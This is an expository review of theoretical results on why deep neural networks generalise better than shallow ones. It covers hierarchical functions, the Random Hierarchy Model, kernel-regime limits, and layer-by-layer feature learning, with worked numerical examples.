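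Natural data must have special structure, because nobody has enough examples to learn an arbitrary rule. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of ImageNet, which has about 10 million images and an estimated 50 effective dimensions. The number of examples needed to cover a space grows exponentially with its dimension, and e⁵⁰ is more than 10²¹. However, several kinds of structure wouldn't explain why depth helps. If a rule depends on only a few directions in the input space, one hidden layer is enough to find them. If a rule adds up contributions from small patches, convolutional networks can learn it even in the kernel regime, where the hidden layers barely change. Hierarchy may be a structure that shallow networks can't exploit.

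### Trees of two-variable functions

Poggio, Mhaskar and colleagues (2017), in *Why and When Can Deep*, calculated how many units a network needs to approximate a hierarchical function. Their main example is a binary tree, in which each function takes two inputs. With eight inputs, the tree has seven functions on three levels:

f(x₁, …, x₈) = h₇(h₅(h₁(x₁, x₂), h₂(x₃, x₄)), h₆(h₃(x₅, x₆), h₄(x₇, x₈)))

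Suppose all the functions have limited steepness and the network must be accurate to within ε everywhere. For d inputs, the theorem's unit count is on the order of ε^(−d) for a shallow ReLU network and (d − 1)·ε^(−2) for a deep one with the same tree structure. With eight inputs and ε = 0.1, those counts are 10⁸ and 700, ignoring constants.

Zhao's grid construction gives the same numbers. The shallow network needs 10⁸ cells, while the deep network needs seven 10 × 10 grids, one for each function in the tree. The deep network's errors pass upwards from level to level, but if no function changes its output by more than the largest change in its inputs, the three levels together produce an error of at most 3ε.

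The advantage shrinks when the functions are very smooth. For functions with m bounded derivatives and networks with smooth activation functions, the exponents become −d/m and −2/m. With m = 4, a shallow network in the example needs about 100 units and a deep one needs 22.

The deep network's connections must include those of the tree, but it can have others too. It doesn't need to share weights. Poggio and colleagues attribute the exponential advantage to locality, meaning that each function has few inputs. They trained five-layer networks with local connections on CIFAR-10, with and without weight sharing, and both did much better than fully connected networks with two and five layers. Neyshabur also found in experiments that locality had a larger effect than weight sharing.

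The figure of 10⁸ is a weaker result than it appears, because it is the number of units that a shallow network needs for the hardest functions of eight variables. Hierarchical functions are a small subset of all such functions, and some of them are easy. For example, the sum x₁ + … + x₈ is a tree of additions, but a shallow network can compute it exactly with two ReLU units. Poggio and colleagues acknowledge that there is no proof that shallow networks badly approximate one of their own examples, a tree of polynomials raised to the power 1,024. The proofs they cite are for particular functions, including those of Telgarsky and of Eldan and Shamir. The theorem of Poggio and colleagues guarantees that deep networks can represent every hierarchical function compactly, but it doesn't show that shallow networks fail on most of them.

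### The Random Hierarchy Model

The tree theorem counts units, whereas test error depends on how many examples a network needs. Cagnetta and colleagues studied this with artificial data, which they call the Random Hierarchy Model. It works like a simple grammar that generates each input from its class label:

1. Choose one of n_c classes.
2. Replace the class label with a tuple of s symbols. Each class has m possible tuples, all equally likely.
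3. Replace each of these symbols with a tuple of s lower-level symbols, again choosing among m possibilities.
4. Continue until there have been L rounds of replacement. The input is the resulting string of d = sᴸ symbols.

Each level has a vocabulary of v symbols. Tuples that can replace the same symbol are synonyms. The rules are random, except that no tuple can come from two different symbols, so every input has exactly one correct label.

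Here is a small example with two classes, two levels, pairs of symbols and three synonyms per symbol:

| Symbol | Possible replacements |
|---|---|
| Class 1 | AA, AB, BC |
| Class 2 | AC, BB, CA |
| A | xy, yz, zz |
| B | xx, yx, zy |
| C | xz, yy, zx |

The string yzxx belongs to class 1, because yz comes from A, xx comes from B, and AB comes from class 1. The string yzzx belongs to class 2, because zx comes from C. These rules generate 54 strings, 27 for each class. A learner sees only strings and class labels, never the symbols A, B and C.

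The number of possible inputs, n_c·m^((d−1)/(s−1)), grows exponentially with their length d. Cagnetta and colleagues trained networks on random subsets of these inputs and measured the error on the rest. They made the networks wide enough to fit the training data and trained them until the loss was almost zero. Any difference in test error is therefore between networks that all fit their training data, as with the differences that need explaining on images.

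The two-layer networks needed a fixed fraction of all possible inputs. Convolutional networks with L hidden layers, whose patches matched the tuples, needed only about

n_c·mᴸ

examples. This is a power of d, because mᴸ = d^(ln m/ln s). Deep fully connected networks, which have no information about the grouping, needed about sᴸ times as many, which is still a power of d. The table applies these rules to pairs of symbols with v = m = n_c = 8.

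| Levels L | Input length d | Possible inputs | Examples needed, deep convolutional | Examples needed, deep fully connected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4,096 | 512 | 2,048 |
| 3 | 8 | 16.8 million | 4,096 | 32,768 |
| 4 | 16 | 2.8 × 10¹⁴ | 32,768 | 524,288 |

With three levels, a deep convolutional network can learn the rule from 4,096 of the 16.8 million inputs, or about one in 4,000. If a two-layer network needed even one hundredth of the inputs, that would be 168,000 examples.

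### How deep networks find the hidden symbols

A learner can discover synonyms by counting. In the small example above, the share of strings that belong to class 1 depends on the starting pair. It is two thirds for xy, yz and zz, one half for xx, yx and zy, and zero for xz, yy and zx. These shares sort the nine pairs into three groups, which correspond to the hidden symbols A, B and C.

Cagnetta and colleagues derived the number of examples from this idea. Take the case with three levels and v = m = n_c = 8, and consider a particular pair of symbols at a particular position:

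- Starting from a given class, there are 8³ = 512 chains of choices that lead to a pair at this position, and 64 possible pairs. Each pair therefore results from 8 chains on average. The random rules make this number vary by about √8, or 35% of the average. This variation is the signal that distinguishes one group of synonyms from another.
- In a training set of P examples, about P/512 belong to a given class and contain a given pair at this position. Sampling makes this count vary by about √(P/512), which is noise.
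- The noise falls to 35% of the average count when P/512 = 8, so P = 4,096.

The same calculation with general parameters gives n_c·mᴸ, the number that the experiments found for deep convolutional networks.

Gradient descent can do this counting. Cagnetta and colleagues analysed a simplified two-layer network that receives only the first tuple of each input, with a separate input unit for every possible tuple. After one step of gradient descent, a hidden unit's response to tuple μ changes in proportion to

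Σ_α a_α·(N(μ, α) − N(μ)/n_c)

Here N(μ) is the number of training examples that contain μ, N(μ, α) is the number of those in class α, and a_α is the unit's output weight for that class. Synonyms have nearly the same counts in a large training set, so the unit comes to respond to them in nearly the same way. Sharing weights across positions doesn't reduce the number of examples needed for this step, because it shrinks the signal and the noise by the same factor.

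Once a network treats synonyms alike, each tuple acts as a single symbol. The string becomes s times shorter, and the next layer can repeat the process. With three levels and s = 2, eight symbols become four, then two, then a class label. A two-layer network can also detect the correlations between tuples and classes, but after its one hidden layer it can only add up the results. This may be why it can't learn how the hidden symbols combine.

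To check whether trained networks work in this way, Cagnetta and colleagues exchanged synonyms and measured how much each hidden layer changed. For layer k, with activations f_k, they computed

S = average of ‖f_k(x) − f_k(x′)‖² / average of ‖f_k(x) − f_k(y)‖²

where x′ is the input x with all tuples at one level replaced by random synonyms, and y is an unrelated input. A value of 0 means that the layer ignores the exchange, and a value of 1 means that the exchange has as much effect as switching to a different input.

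In the case with three levels and v = m = n_c = 8, the second and later layers became insensitive to exchanges of the lowest-level synonyms. Insensitivity to second-level synonyms began at the third layer, and to third-level synonyms at the fourth. The first layer can't in general become insensitive to synonym exchanges because, before any nonlinear step, a unit only computes a weighted sum. To give synonyms equal sums, its 16 weights for a pair would have to satisfy 56 conditions.

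The sensitivity dropped at the same training set size as the test error. In networks trained with other values of L and v, it dropped at different sizes, but the curves coincided when the training set size was divided by n_c·mᴸ. This closely matches the proposed mechanism but doesn't by itself prove that ignoring synonyms causes the low test error.

Cagnetta and colleagues also tested whether the correlations are necessary, by choosing rules under which every tuple was equally common in every class, so that tuple frequencies gave no information about the class. Deep convolutional networks then did little better than guessing, even when they trained on more than 90% of all possible inputs. Their architecture still matched the hierarchy in the data, but without the correlations they had no way to start learning it.

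### How far the experiments support an exponential gap

There is much less evidence for two-layer networks than for deep ones. Cagnetta and colleagues tested them only with pairs and two levels (L = 2), so every input had four symbols. When they varied the vocabulary size v, the number of examples needed grew as v⁴, in proportion to the number of possible inputs. This fits an exponent of 2ᴸ, which would make the growth exponential in the input length d. But it fits an exponent of 2L equally well, since both equal 4 when L = 2, and that would make the growth only a power of d. With three levels and v = 8, the number needed would be a fixed fraction of 16.8 million if the exponent is 2ᴸ and of 262,144 if it is 2L, so experiments with three levels could distinguish the two.

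The comparison also used different standards. It counted the examples a two-layer network needed to reduce its error to 70% of that of random guessing, while the deep networks had to reach 10%. With eight classes, these thresholds are errors of 61% and 9%. The looser standard favours the two-layer networks, so it does not explain their poor results. But the experiments therefore don't show how many examples two-layer networks need to learn the task well.

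In this task, depth reduces the number of examples needed only if training changes the hidden layers. Cagnetta and colleagues also trained deep convolutional networks in the kernel regime, where the hidden layers barely change, again on data with two levels. These networks had the right number of layers and the right patches, but their error stayed well above zero even when the training set contained nearly all possible inputs. They could use the direct correlations between tuples and classes, but couldn't build new representations from them.

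### A proof for deep networks

*Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* proves that a deep network can learn the model from about mᴸ examples, up to factors that grow more slowly. The network has one convolutional layer per level, and the layers are trained in order from the bottom up. Each layer learns to predict the class from a single tuple at its level, so its output approximates the probability of each class given that tuple. These probabilities are nearly identical for synonyms and different for tuples that are not synonyms, so the next layer can use them in place of the hidden symbol.

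The main difficulty is that small errors in one layer could grow in the layers above. The proof turns each tuple's representation into a large set of random waves, which makes different tuples almost perpendicular while keeping slightly different versions of the same tuple close together. The accuracy required of a layer then depends only logarithmically on the accuracy required of the next. The bottom layer needs most of the examples, since each layer needs about m times fewer than the one below it.

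The theorem has several conditions:

- The network's designer knows the tuple size s and builds the network to match. The rules themselves remain unknown.
- Every symbol has the same number of synonyms, no tuple can come from two symbols, and no possible tuple is extremely rare.
- Tuples that are not synonyms have detectably different class probabilities. The paper proves that this holds for random rules in which the first symbol of each tuple is evenly distributed, provided that m, s and v grow with the logarithm of the input length.
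- Training handles one layer at a time and fits only that layer's final weights, so each stage is an ordinary regression problem. Standard training adjusts all layers together.

The guarantee is also loose for short inputs. It contains a factor of v²m²sL, which is about 24,600 for three levels with v = m = 8. This factor alone raises the bound from 512 to 12.6 million examples, and only 16.8 million inputs exist.

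The proof covers only half of the claimed separation. The other half, that shallow networks need exponentially many examples, is still a conjecture. The paper describes the shallow bound as "heuristic and empirically verified", but the experiments supporting it used only two levels.

*Deep Networks Learn Deep Hierarchical Models* (2026) proves a related result for residual networks, in which each block adds its output to its input. These networks also train layer by layer, and they don't need to be given the arrangement of the hierarchy. However, the training data must include the correct intermediate results as well as the final labels, according to *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining*. This makes the task much easier. In the small grammar above, the training data would have to show which pairs come from A, B and C.

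### Hierarchical functions that remain hard

Some hierarchical functions are hard for every learner. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) proves that when very wide hierarchical networks with random weights produce the target functions, no method can make the error fall faster than n^(−3/d), where n is the number of examples and d is the full input dimension. With 30 dimensions, halving the error takes at least 1,024 times as many examples, however deep the learner is. The paper concludes that such functions are poor models of learnable tasks, despite their hierarchical structure.

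The difference from the Random Hierarchy Model is probably due to how much information passes from one level to the next. In that model, each tuple passes on only one of v symbols, so the problem shrinks at every level. In a very wide random network, each patch passes on many values.

Functions whose parts don't correlate with their output are hard to learn for a different reason. The best-known example is parity, which is whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. A tree of two-input functions can compute parity, but knowing all but one of the digits reveals nothing about the answer. As with Telgarsky's sawtooth, a compact deep solution exists, but gradient descent has almost no information to help find it.

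Depth can therefore reduce the number of examples needed in the way proposed only if the data have several levels, each part passes on a small summary, and the parts correlate detectably with the label.

### Whether images and text fit the model

Cagnetta and colleagues offer a rough comparison with CIFAR-10. With 10 classes, three levels and 5 to 15 synonyms per symbol, the formula n_c·mᴸ gives about 1,000 to 30,000 examples, which they consider comparable to what modern networks need. But they chose numbers of levels and synonyms that seemed reasonable, and did not measure them. Changing these values can make the formula match almost any plausible result, since two levels with five synonyms would give 250 examples and four levels with 15 would give about 500,000.

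Results on real images partly agree with the model. Extra layers help most when their units take input from small patches. In the image classifier InceptionV1, a larger relative of the small Inception network that Zhang and colleagues trained, a unit that responds to cars takes its main inputs from units that respond to wheels, windows and car bodies. A successful network can therefore use a hierarchy of parts, though this doesn't show that the task requires one.

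Other results, on CIFAR-10, don't fit the Random Hierarchy Model. In the model, deep fully connected networks need far fewer examples than the shallow law predicts once the hierarchy has several levels. On CIFAR-10, extra fully connected layers helped Zhang and colleagues only slightly and made Neyshabur's results worse. Zhang and colleagues' two-layer network also classified half of the test images correctly after training on 50,000 images. If images followed the model with many levels, and two-layer networks needed a fixed fraction of all possible inputs, that network should have done little better than guessing.

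A shortage of inputs alone cannot explain the shallow network's errors on speech either, because Ba and Caruana's two-layer student did much better when trained on the same inputs with different targets.

These differences arise partly because the Random Hierarchy Model omits much of what makes images and text difficult, and some of what makes them easy. Its parts always appear in the same positions, while a wheel can be anywhere in a photograph. Its tuples are never ambiguous, as words often are, its synonyms are all equally common, and its rules contain no errors. It also lacks cues such as colour and background, which can reveal a good deal about an image's class without any analysis of its parts. Cagnetta and colleagues suggest adding errors and unequal frequencies to the model.

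Follow-up work from 2024 to 2026 has made the model more realistic. *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* lists studies that apply it to language acquisition, to diffusion models (which generate data by removing noise) and to features of very unequal frequency. Another study derives scaling laws, which relate error to the amount of training data, from the statistics of natural language. The explanation for depth still needs evidence that networks trained on real data need fewer examples because they group interchangeable parts. Cagnetta and colleagues propose testing this in language models by swapping synonyms and measuring how the hidden layers respond, as they did with artificial strings.

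Hierarchy is a plausible partial explanation of why depth helps networks generalise on images. It accounts well for the benefit of adding local layers, but poorly for the behaviour of fully connected networks.

### Networks as programs

*Deep learning as program synthesis*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, proposes a broader version of the idea, in which networks generalise when they learn something like a computer program. A program here is a solution composed of simple steps, each of which takes only a few inputs, with some steps reused for several purposes. A lookup table is the opposite, because it stores a separate answer for every input. The essay's hypothesis, which it says still needs a precise formulation, is that deep learning amounts to a search for simple programs that explain the data.

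The essay's best evidence comes from networks that researchers have reverse-engineered. One is a small transformer that learned to do modular addition by turning numbers into angles and adding the angles. Another is InceptionV1, in which the same edge detectors help recognise wheels, faces and buildings. The essay also relies on depth separation theorems, because the functions in them usually have a step-by-step structure.

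The position, as clarified in the discussion below the essay, requires both that networks favour simple solutions and that real tasks have simple solutions. The second requirement is a claim about the world, so studying networks alone cannot establish it.

This claim is limited because short programs are not always easy to learn. A pseudorandom function is a short program whose outputs no efficient method can distinguish from random ones. A large network can contain such a function in its weights, but no ordinary training run could discover it from examples, since that would break the cryptography based on it. Parity is a milder case. One commenter notes that networks can learn the parity of k out of n digits in close to nᵏ steps, which is feasible for three digits out of 100 but not for 20. The author accepts both examples and concludes that which programs gradient descent finds must depend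 on more than their length. The hypothesis is therefore incomplete without an explanation of which programs training can reach, and the Random Hierarchy Model provides one for a single family of tasks.

Another commenter asks whether the word "program" adds anything to "simple function". Test error depends only on the function a network computes, so a lookup table and an algorithm that give the same answers everywhere generalise equally well. The author replies that gradient descent acts on the weights. Two networks that compute the same function in different ways can have different gradients, so further training can change them differently. This is true, but it makes the hypothesis harder to test, because nobody has yet defined when two settings of continuous weights implement the same program.

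The essay also argues that failing to find a program inside a network is weak evidence that none exists, because researchers may be looking at the wrong level of detail. It compares this with trying to understand a video game by examining a chip's individual transistors. But if no failed search could count against the hypothesis, it would explain very little. Better tests use tasks whose steps are known in advance. In the Random Hierarchy Model, the program replaces each tuple with its hidden symbol, level by level. It would be evidence against the hypothesis if a network predicted new strings accurately while its hidden layers still reacted strongly to synonym exchanges, or if networks generalised well on many such tasks without reusing any intermediate results.

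The position also doesn't fully explain why depth helps. Gromov's two-layer network also learned modular addition with waves, so a shallow network can learn a compact algorithm when the task needs only one nonlinear step. Even if all networks that generalise do so by learning programs, depth would matter only for tasks whose programs need several steps in sequence.

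## Learning features layer by layer

A network can carry out several steps in sequence only if each hidden layer computes something the next layer can use. Random hidden layers are unlikely to do this, so depth might help only when training substantially changes the hidden layers. Very wide networks provide a test of this idea, because their hidden layers barely change during training and their predictions follow a known formula.

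### The kernel regime

In a very wide network, no single weight has to move far to fit the training data. For example, a two-layer network might add up the contributions of m hidden units and divide the sum by √m. A small change to one weight then changes the output by about 1/√m times as much. If training moves m weights by about 1/√m each, all in directions that push the output towards the label, the output changes by m × 1/√m × 1/√m = 1, which is enough to fit the label. With a million hidden units, each weight moves by only about 0.001, so the units respond to nearly the same inputs as before training.

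A first-order expansion around the initial weights θ₀ then describes the network throughout training:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀)·(θ − θ₀)

Here ∇f(x; θ₀) lists the slopes of the output with respect to every parameter. These slopes depend on the input and on the random initial weights, but not on the labels. They act as a fixed list of features, and training only decides how much weight each one gets, as in linear regression. This is the kernel regime, also called the lazy regime. The similarity of two inputs, as measured by these features, is the neural tangent kernel:

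K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀)·∇f(x′; θ₀)

As the width grows, K approaches a function that depends only on the architecture and the distribution of the initial weights. Arora, Du and colleagues (2019), in *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net*, proved that a wide enough fully connected ReLU network, trained to the end on the squared loss from a small initial output, makes nearly the same predictions as

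f(x) = c₁K(x, x₁) + … + cₙK(x, xₙ)

where the coefficients c₁, …, cₙ are the ones that fit all n training labels. Adding layers changes the slopes and therefore the kernel, so depth could still matter even though the features are fixed.

### Depth with fixed features

For fully connected ReLU networks, it hardly does. Bietti and Bach (2020), in *Deep Equals Shallow for ReLU Networks in Kernel Regimes*, considered inputs spread uniformly over a sphere in d dimensions. Any function on the sphere is a sum of components with different frequencies k, and the kernel has an eigenvalue μₖ for each frequency. The smaller the eigenvalue, the harder it is for the kernel to fit that component. Bietti and Bach proved that at high frequencies

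μₖ ≈ C·k^(−d)

for any fixed number of hidden layers from two upwards. The number of layers affects only the constant C. The kernel of a two-layer network follows the same law, except that without biases it misses either the odd or the even high frequencies. Apart from this exception, deep and shallow kernels can represent exactly the same functions.

The reason lies in how the kernel treats two nearly identical inputs. Suppose that training adjusts only the output layer, and let 1 − t be the cosine of the angle between the inputs. For one hidden layer, the kernel is

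κ(1 − t) = 1 − t + 0.30·t^(3/2) + …

A second hidden layer applies κ to this result, which gives 1 − t + 0.60·t^(3/2) + … . The coefficient doubles, but the power 3/2, which determines how fast the eigenvalues shrink, stays the same. When all the layers train, the corresponding power is 1/2 at every depth. For units that output only 0 or 1, the kernel starts with a t^(1/2) term, which becomes t^(1/4) with a second layer and t^(1/8) with a third, so depth does enlarge the set of functions. But gradient descent cannot train hidden layers made of these units, because their slopes are zero almost everywhere.

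Bietti and Bach also tested the kernels on real images. With one to four hidden layers, the neural tangent kernel's accuracy stayed between 98.46% and 98.53% on MNIST, and between 90.50% and 90.65% on Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing. Both tasks are easy, which leaves little room for depth to help. Even on CIFAR-10, ordinary fully connected networks gained only about 3 points from two extra layers, so a flat result for their kernels is weak evidence about feature learning. Convolutional networks are a better test because depth helps them more.

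Arora and colleagues computed the exact neural tangent kernel for convolutional networks and compared it with trained networks on CIFAR-10. The trained networks had 1,024 channels per layer and used no data augmentation, batch normalisation, dropout or weight decay. In half of the comparisons, the last step before the output averaged each channel over all positions in the image. The table shows their test accuracies.

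| Hidden layers | Trained network | Kernel | Trained network, with averaging | Kernel, with averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 59.97% | 64.47% | 63.81% | 70.47% |
| 3 | 60.20% | 65.52% | 80.93% | 75.93% |
| 5 | 64.11% | 66.03% | 83.75% | 76.73% |
| 10 | 69.48% | 65.90% | 82.92% | 77.43% |
| 20 | 75.57% | 64.09% | 83.30% | 77.08% |

All the trained networks reached full training accuracy except the one with two hidden layers and no averaging, so nearly all these differences are between models that fit their training data perfectly. Without averaging, going from 3 to 20 hidden layers raises the trained network's test accuracy by 15.4 points, while the kernel's falls slightly. This is good evidence that most of the benefit of depth in that architecture comes from changes in the hidden layers during training.

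Depth can also help when the features are fixed. In the columns with averaging, the kernel gains 7 points between 2 and 10 hidden layers, probably because each unit depends on a larger patch of the image as layers are added. The patch is 5 by 5 pixels after two layers and 21 by 21 after ten. The trained network gains much more, about 20 points between 2 and 5 layers.

Learned features are not always better than fixed ones. With two hidden layers, the kernels beat the trained networks, and kernels can also do better when training data are scarce. *Harnessing the Power of Infinitely Wide Deep Nets on Small-data Tasks* (2019) compared kernels with a trained 34-layer ResNet, using 10 to 1,280 CIFAR-10 images for training. With 640 images, a kernel with 14 convolutional layers reached 42.6% accuracy, the ResNet 41.7%, and a kernel with 5 layers 41.2%. With 1,280 images, the ResNet could overtake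 the kernels.

### What one hidden layer can learn

A two-layer network outside the kernel regime can also learn features, so the comparison between deep and shallow networks depends on which features each can learn. Each hidden unit responds to a weighted sum of the inputs, and training can turn its weights towards the directions that matter for the label. Nichani, Damian and Lee (2023), in *Provable Guarantees for Nonlinear Feature Learning in Three-Layer Neural Networks*, describe earlier proofs that two-layer networks efficiently learn functions that depend on the input only through a few such directions, f(x) = g(u₁·x, …, uᵣ·x).

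In the simplest case, the target function depends on only one direction u, so f(x) = g(u·x), and the inputs are normally distributed. In the first step of gradient descent, a hidden unit's weights w change by an amount proportional to the average of f(x)·x over the inputs for which the unit is active. By symmetry, this average lies in the plane containing u and w. The weights therefore turn towards u (or away from it), unless g happens to make the average's component along u zero. Once enough units line up with u, the output layer only has to fit a curve in one variable.

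If g is a polynomial of degree p, a kernel method needs about dᵖ examples, while two-layer networks that learn features need only about d if the average slope of g isn't zero. For a cubic polynomial and d = 2,352 inputs, the kernel method needs about 13 billion examples and the networks need a few thousand, ignoring constants. In the earlier example, the label is the sign of one input number, so it also depends on a single direction.

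A two-layer network can be as good as any learner on a suitable task. Defilippis and colleagues studied networks whose hidden units square their input, trained on noisy labels from a network of the same kind. The target is a sum of squared projections in which the i-th projection has strength i^(−γ). With the best amount of weight decay, the excess error shrinks as

(n/d)^(−1 + 1/(2γ))

while n/d is much smaller than d. For γ = 1, halving the error takes four times as many examples. No method can improve on this rate, so extra layers could not either. The derivation is partly heuristic and describes the weights that minimise the loss, without proving that gradient descent reaches them.

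These networks can therefore learn a quadratic function of the input, written xᵀAx, where A is a table of coefficients. A target that applies another nonlinear function to that quadratic is harder for them to learn, because it requires a second step.

### Staircases

For training to discover a target's steps one at a time, each step must give some sign of what the next one is. Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2021), in *The staircase property*, described a condition of this kind for inputs of +1 and −1. Any function of such inputs is a weighted sum of products of variables. It has the staircase property if learners can reach its longer products from shorter ones that are also in the sum, by adding variables along the way. An example is

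f(x) = x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃

Suppose there are 100 variables, each equally likely to be +1 or −1. The average of f(x)·x₁ is 1, while the average of f(x)·xⱼ is 0 for every other variable, so a learner can find x₁ by testing 100 variables. It can then multiply x₁ by each of the other 99 variables and find that only x₁x₂ correlates with f. Multiplying x₁x₂ by each of the remaining 98 variables identifies x₁x₂x₃. If the target were x₁x₂x₃ alone, which is a parity problem, no single variable or pair would correlate with it, and the learner would have to search 161,700 triples.

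Abbe and colleagues proved that deep networks can learn functions with this property in polynomial time by combining simpler features into more complex ones from layer to layer. The proof uses coordinate descent on one layer at a time. In their experiments, ResNets trained with ordinary stochastic gradient descent also learned such functions.

The three-term example does not separate deep networks from shallow ones, because it depends on only three variables, and Nichani and colleagues note that two-layer networks can also learn such sparse functions. Depth matters more when the products involve many variables, as in the ten-level function that Ren and colleagues used.

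### What a second hidden layer adds

Three papers examine what a second nonlinear layer adds when a network is trained by gradient descent. Two of them call the larger network "three-layer" because they count the output layer.

*Optimization-Based Separations for Neural Networks* (Safran and Lee, 2021) uses a target that is 1 inside a ball around the origin and 0 outside it, with a radius between 1 and 2. The deeper network has a layer of random hidden units that stay fixed. Gradient descent trains only the weights used to sum their outputs, and a final unit clips the sum to between 0 and 1. No weights follow this unit, so the network has a second nonlinear step but not, strictly speaking, a second hidden layer. Clipping makes the task much easier because the sum only has to be above 1 inside the ball and below 0 outside, and clipping produces the sharp edge.

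Safran and Lee proved that this network needs only polynomially many units, examples and training steps. But their guarantee is extremely loose, requiring at least 12,000⁴ units (about 2 × 10¹⁶) and more examples than the cube of that number. They did not try to reduce the constants.

They also proved two limits for networks with one hidden layer and no clipping:

- For a certain distribution that produces some very large inputs, the squared error is at least a constant times 1/d⁴ unless the network has exponentially many units. This holds for any training method and any number of examples.
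- For inputs that are the sum of two random unit vectors, gradient descent with a stable step size cannot reach a squared error ε below 1/400 unless its running time is exponential in d or in 1/√ε, whichever is smaller.

The first limit concerns very small errors, since 1/d⁴ is 10⁻⁸ for d = 100 inputs. The second covers larger errors, but for any fixed ε it allows a running time that is a power of d.

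This result also shows that depth can help even when the large hidden layer stays random. The improvement comes from the extra nonlinear step, and training has to learn the quantity that enters it.

Nichani and colleagues gave the second hidden layer more to do. Their target is g(xᵀAx), for an unknown table A and an unknown function g. The inputs are uniform on a sphere, and A must not concentrate on a few directions. In one example, the target depends on how much of the input's squared length lies in a hidden subspace with half the dimensions. Training has two stages:

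1. The first hidden layer keeps its random weights. The second starts with all its weights at zero and takes a single gradient step.
2. After new random biases are in place, gradient descent trains only the output weights, on fresh examples.

After the first stage, every active unit in the second layer receives the same quantity, up to sign and a bias:

φ(x′) = average over x of f(x)·K(x, x′)

where f is the target and K is the similarity of the first layer's outputs for two inputs. This averaging shrinks the parts of f that are polynomials of degree k by a factor of about dᵏ, so the lowest degree present dominates. The target has no constant part, because its average is zero, and no linear part, because x and −x have the same label. The quadratic part is therefore the largest that remains, and it is nearly proportional to xᵀAx, because xᵀAx is close to normally distributed when d is large.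 The second layer has thus found the hidden quadratic, and the output layer only has to fit g.

This takes about d⁴ examples, or d² if the first layer's activation function has no constant or linear component. When g is a polynomial of degree p, networks in the kernel regime need about d^(2p) examples. With d = 100 and p = 4, layer-by-layer learning therefore takes about 10⁸ examples, or 10⁴ with the restricted activation function, compared with 10¹⁶ in the kernel regime. Nichani and colleagues only conjecture that two-layer networks that learn features need a number of examples that grows as d to a power proportional to p.

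They did prove a limit for two-layer networks when g is a ReLU and A has a particular form. To reach a squared error of ε, the width or the largest weight must be at least

C₁·(dε)^(C₂/√ε)

where C₁ and C₂ are constants. For a fixed ε, this is again only a power of d. It grows faster than any power if ε has to shrink as d increases. The deeper network's guaranteed error does shrink, in proportion to d^(−1/6), but d must increase 64-fold to halve it. The theorem therefore establishes a gap for very large inputs without showing how large it is for inputs of ordinary size.

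In Dandi, Pesce and colleagues (2025), in *The Computational Advantage of Depth*, training also adjusts the first hidden layer. The target first reduces the d inputs to a smaller number of projections, then combines these into a single number h. One example uses √d projections:

f(x) = tanh(3h), with h = (a₁P(w₁·x) + a₂P(w₂·x) + …)/d^(1/4)

Here P(z) = (z² − 1) + (z³ − 3z), and the weights aⱼ are random. Dandi and colleagues estimate how many examples each learner needs when the inputs are normally distributed. The right-hand column omits constants.

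| Learner | What it can learn | Examples | With d = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel | Quadratic approximation | d² | 1 million |
| Kernel | Cubic approximation | d³ | 1 billion |
| One hidden layer | The projections and a cubic approximation | d^1.5 | 32,000 |
| One hidden layer | The next terms | d³ | 1 billion |
| Two hidden layers | The whole function | d^1.5 | 32,000 |

The estimates come from counting coefficients. The √d projections have d weights each, so finding them takes about d^1.5 examples. After that, a two-layer network behaves like a set of fixed random features applied to √d variables instead of d. A cubic polynomial in √d variables has about d^1.5 coefficients, so the same examples are enough to fit it. But tanh is not a polynomial, and each further term in a polynomial approximation requires many more examples. With a second hidden layer, the network can instead use the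 cubic fit to represent h itself, and fitting a function of that one number takes few examples.

Dandi and colleagues proved the result for two hidden layers under a special procedure that trains the first layer on fresh batches, resets the second and gives it one large, rescaled gradient step, then fits the output weights by regression with a penalty on their size. The proof assumes equal weights aⱼ, several conditions on the activation functions, and a correlation between h and the label. The limit for two-layer networks rests on a heuristic argument supported by simulations. In those simulations, both kinds of network began to learn at about d^1.5 examples, and the deeper one eventually reached a lower error than the best predicted for the shallow one. Ordinary training of all the layers at once also worked for the deeper network.

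### How later layers correct earlier ones

These proofs train each layer once and then leave it alone. Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Backward Feature Correction*, argue that this misses an important part of deep learning, because later layers can improve the features in earlier ones. They illustrate the problem with the target

x₁⁴ + 2x₂⁴ + 0.1·(x₁⁴ + 2x₂⁴ + x₃²)²

Ideally, the early layers would learn x₁⁴ + 2x₂⁴, and a later layer would use it to build the last term. But if the early layers are trained alone, they fit the whole target with a polynomial of degree 4. The best fit might be something like (x₁² + 0.32x₃²)² + 2x₂⁴, which includes x₃ to approximate part of the last term. Later layers would then have to work with the wrong feature. If all the layers are trained together, the later ones gradually learn the last term. This leaves less of it for the early layers to approximate, and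 x₃ disappears from their features.

Allen-Zhu and Li proved that this happens in networks whose units square their input and in which some connections skip layers. The target is a similar network whose layers contribute with decreasing strengths α₂ = 1, α₃, α₄ and so on. When the first ℓ layers have trained well, the squared error of the features in an earlier layer j is at most about

α²_(ℓ+1)/α²_j

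With strengths of 1, 0.1 and 0.01, the features of layer 2 have an error of about 0.01 if training stops at that layer, and about 0.0001 once layer 3 has also trained. The complete network learns the target from polynomially many examples.

The proof requires the decreasing strengths. Allen-Zhu and Li support this assumption with CIFAR-10 results: two hidden layers are enough to classify more than 75% of the images, while going from depth 7 to 8 adds less than one point. The number of layers L must also grow more slowly than log log d. Even when the input size d is one million, log₂ log₂ d is only 4.3, so "very deep" in the theorem refers to a limit that no practical input size approaches.

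Their experiments on real images are consistent with this. When they trained only the first layer of an AlexNet, its filters stopped improving within 80 epochs, then improved again once they trained the other layers too. In moderately wide networks of two standard convolutional designs, training one layer at a time stopped raising test accuracy after about three layers, well below the accuracy reached by training all the layers together.

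*Greedy Layerwise Learning Can Scale to ImageNet* (2018) seems to contradict this. It also builds networks one layer at a time, but it trains each new layer together with a small auxiliary network that predicts the class. A convolutional network with one hidden layer reached 61% on CIFAR-10 but only 12.3% on ImageNet, so ImageNet is the harder test of whether layers trained this way are useful to the layers above them. The method passes this test, as the paper's title indicates.

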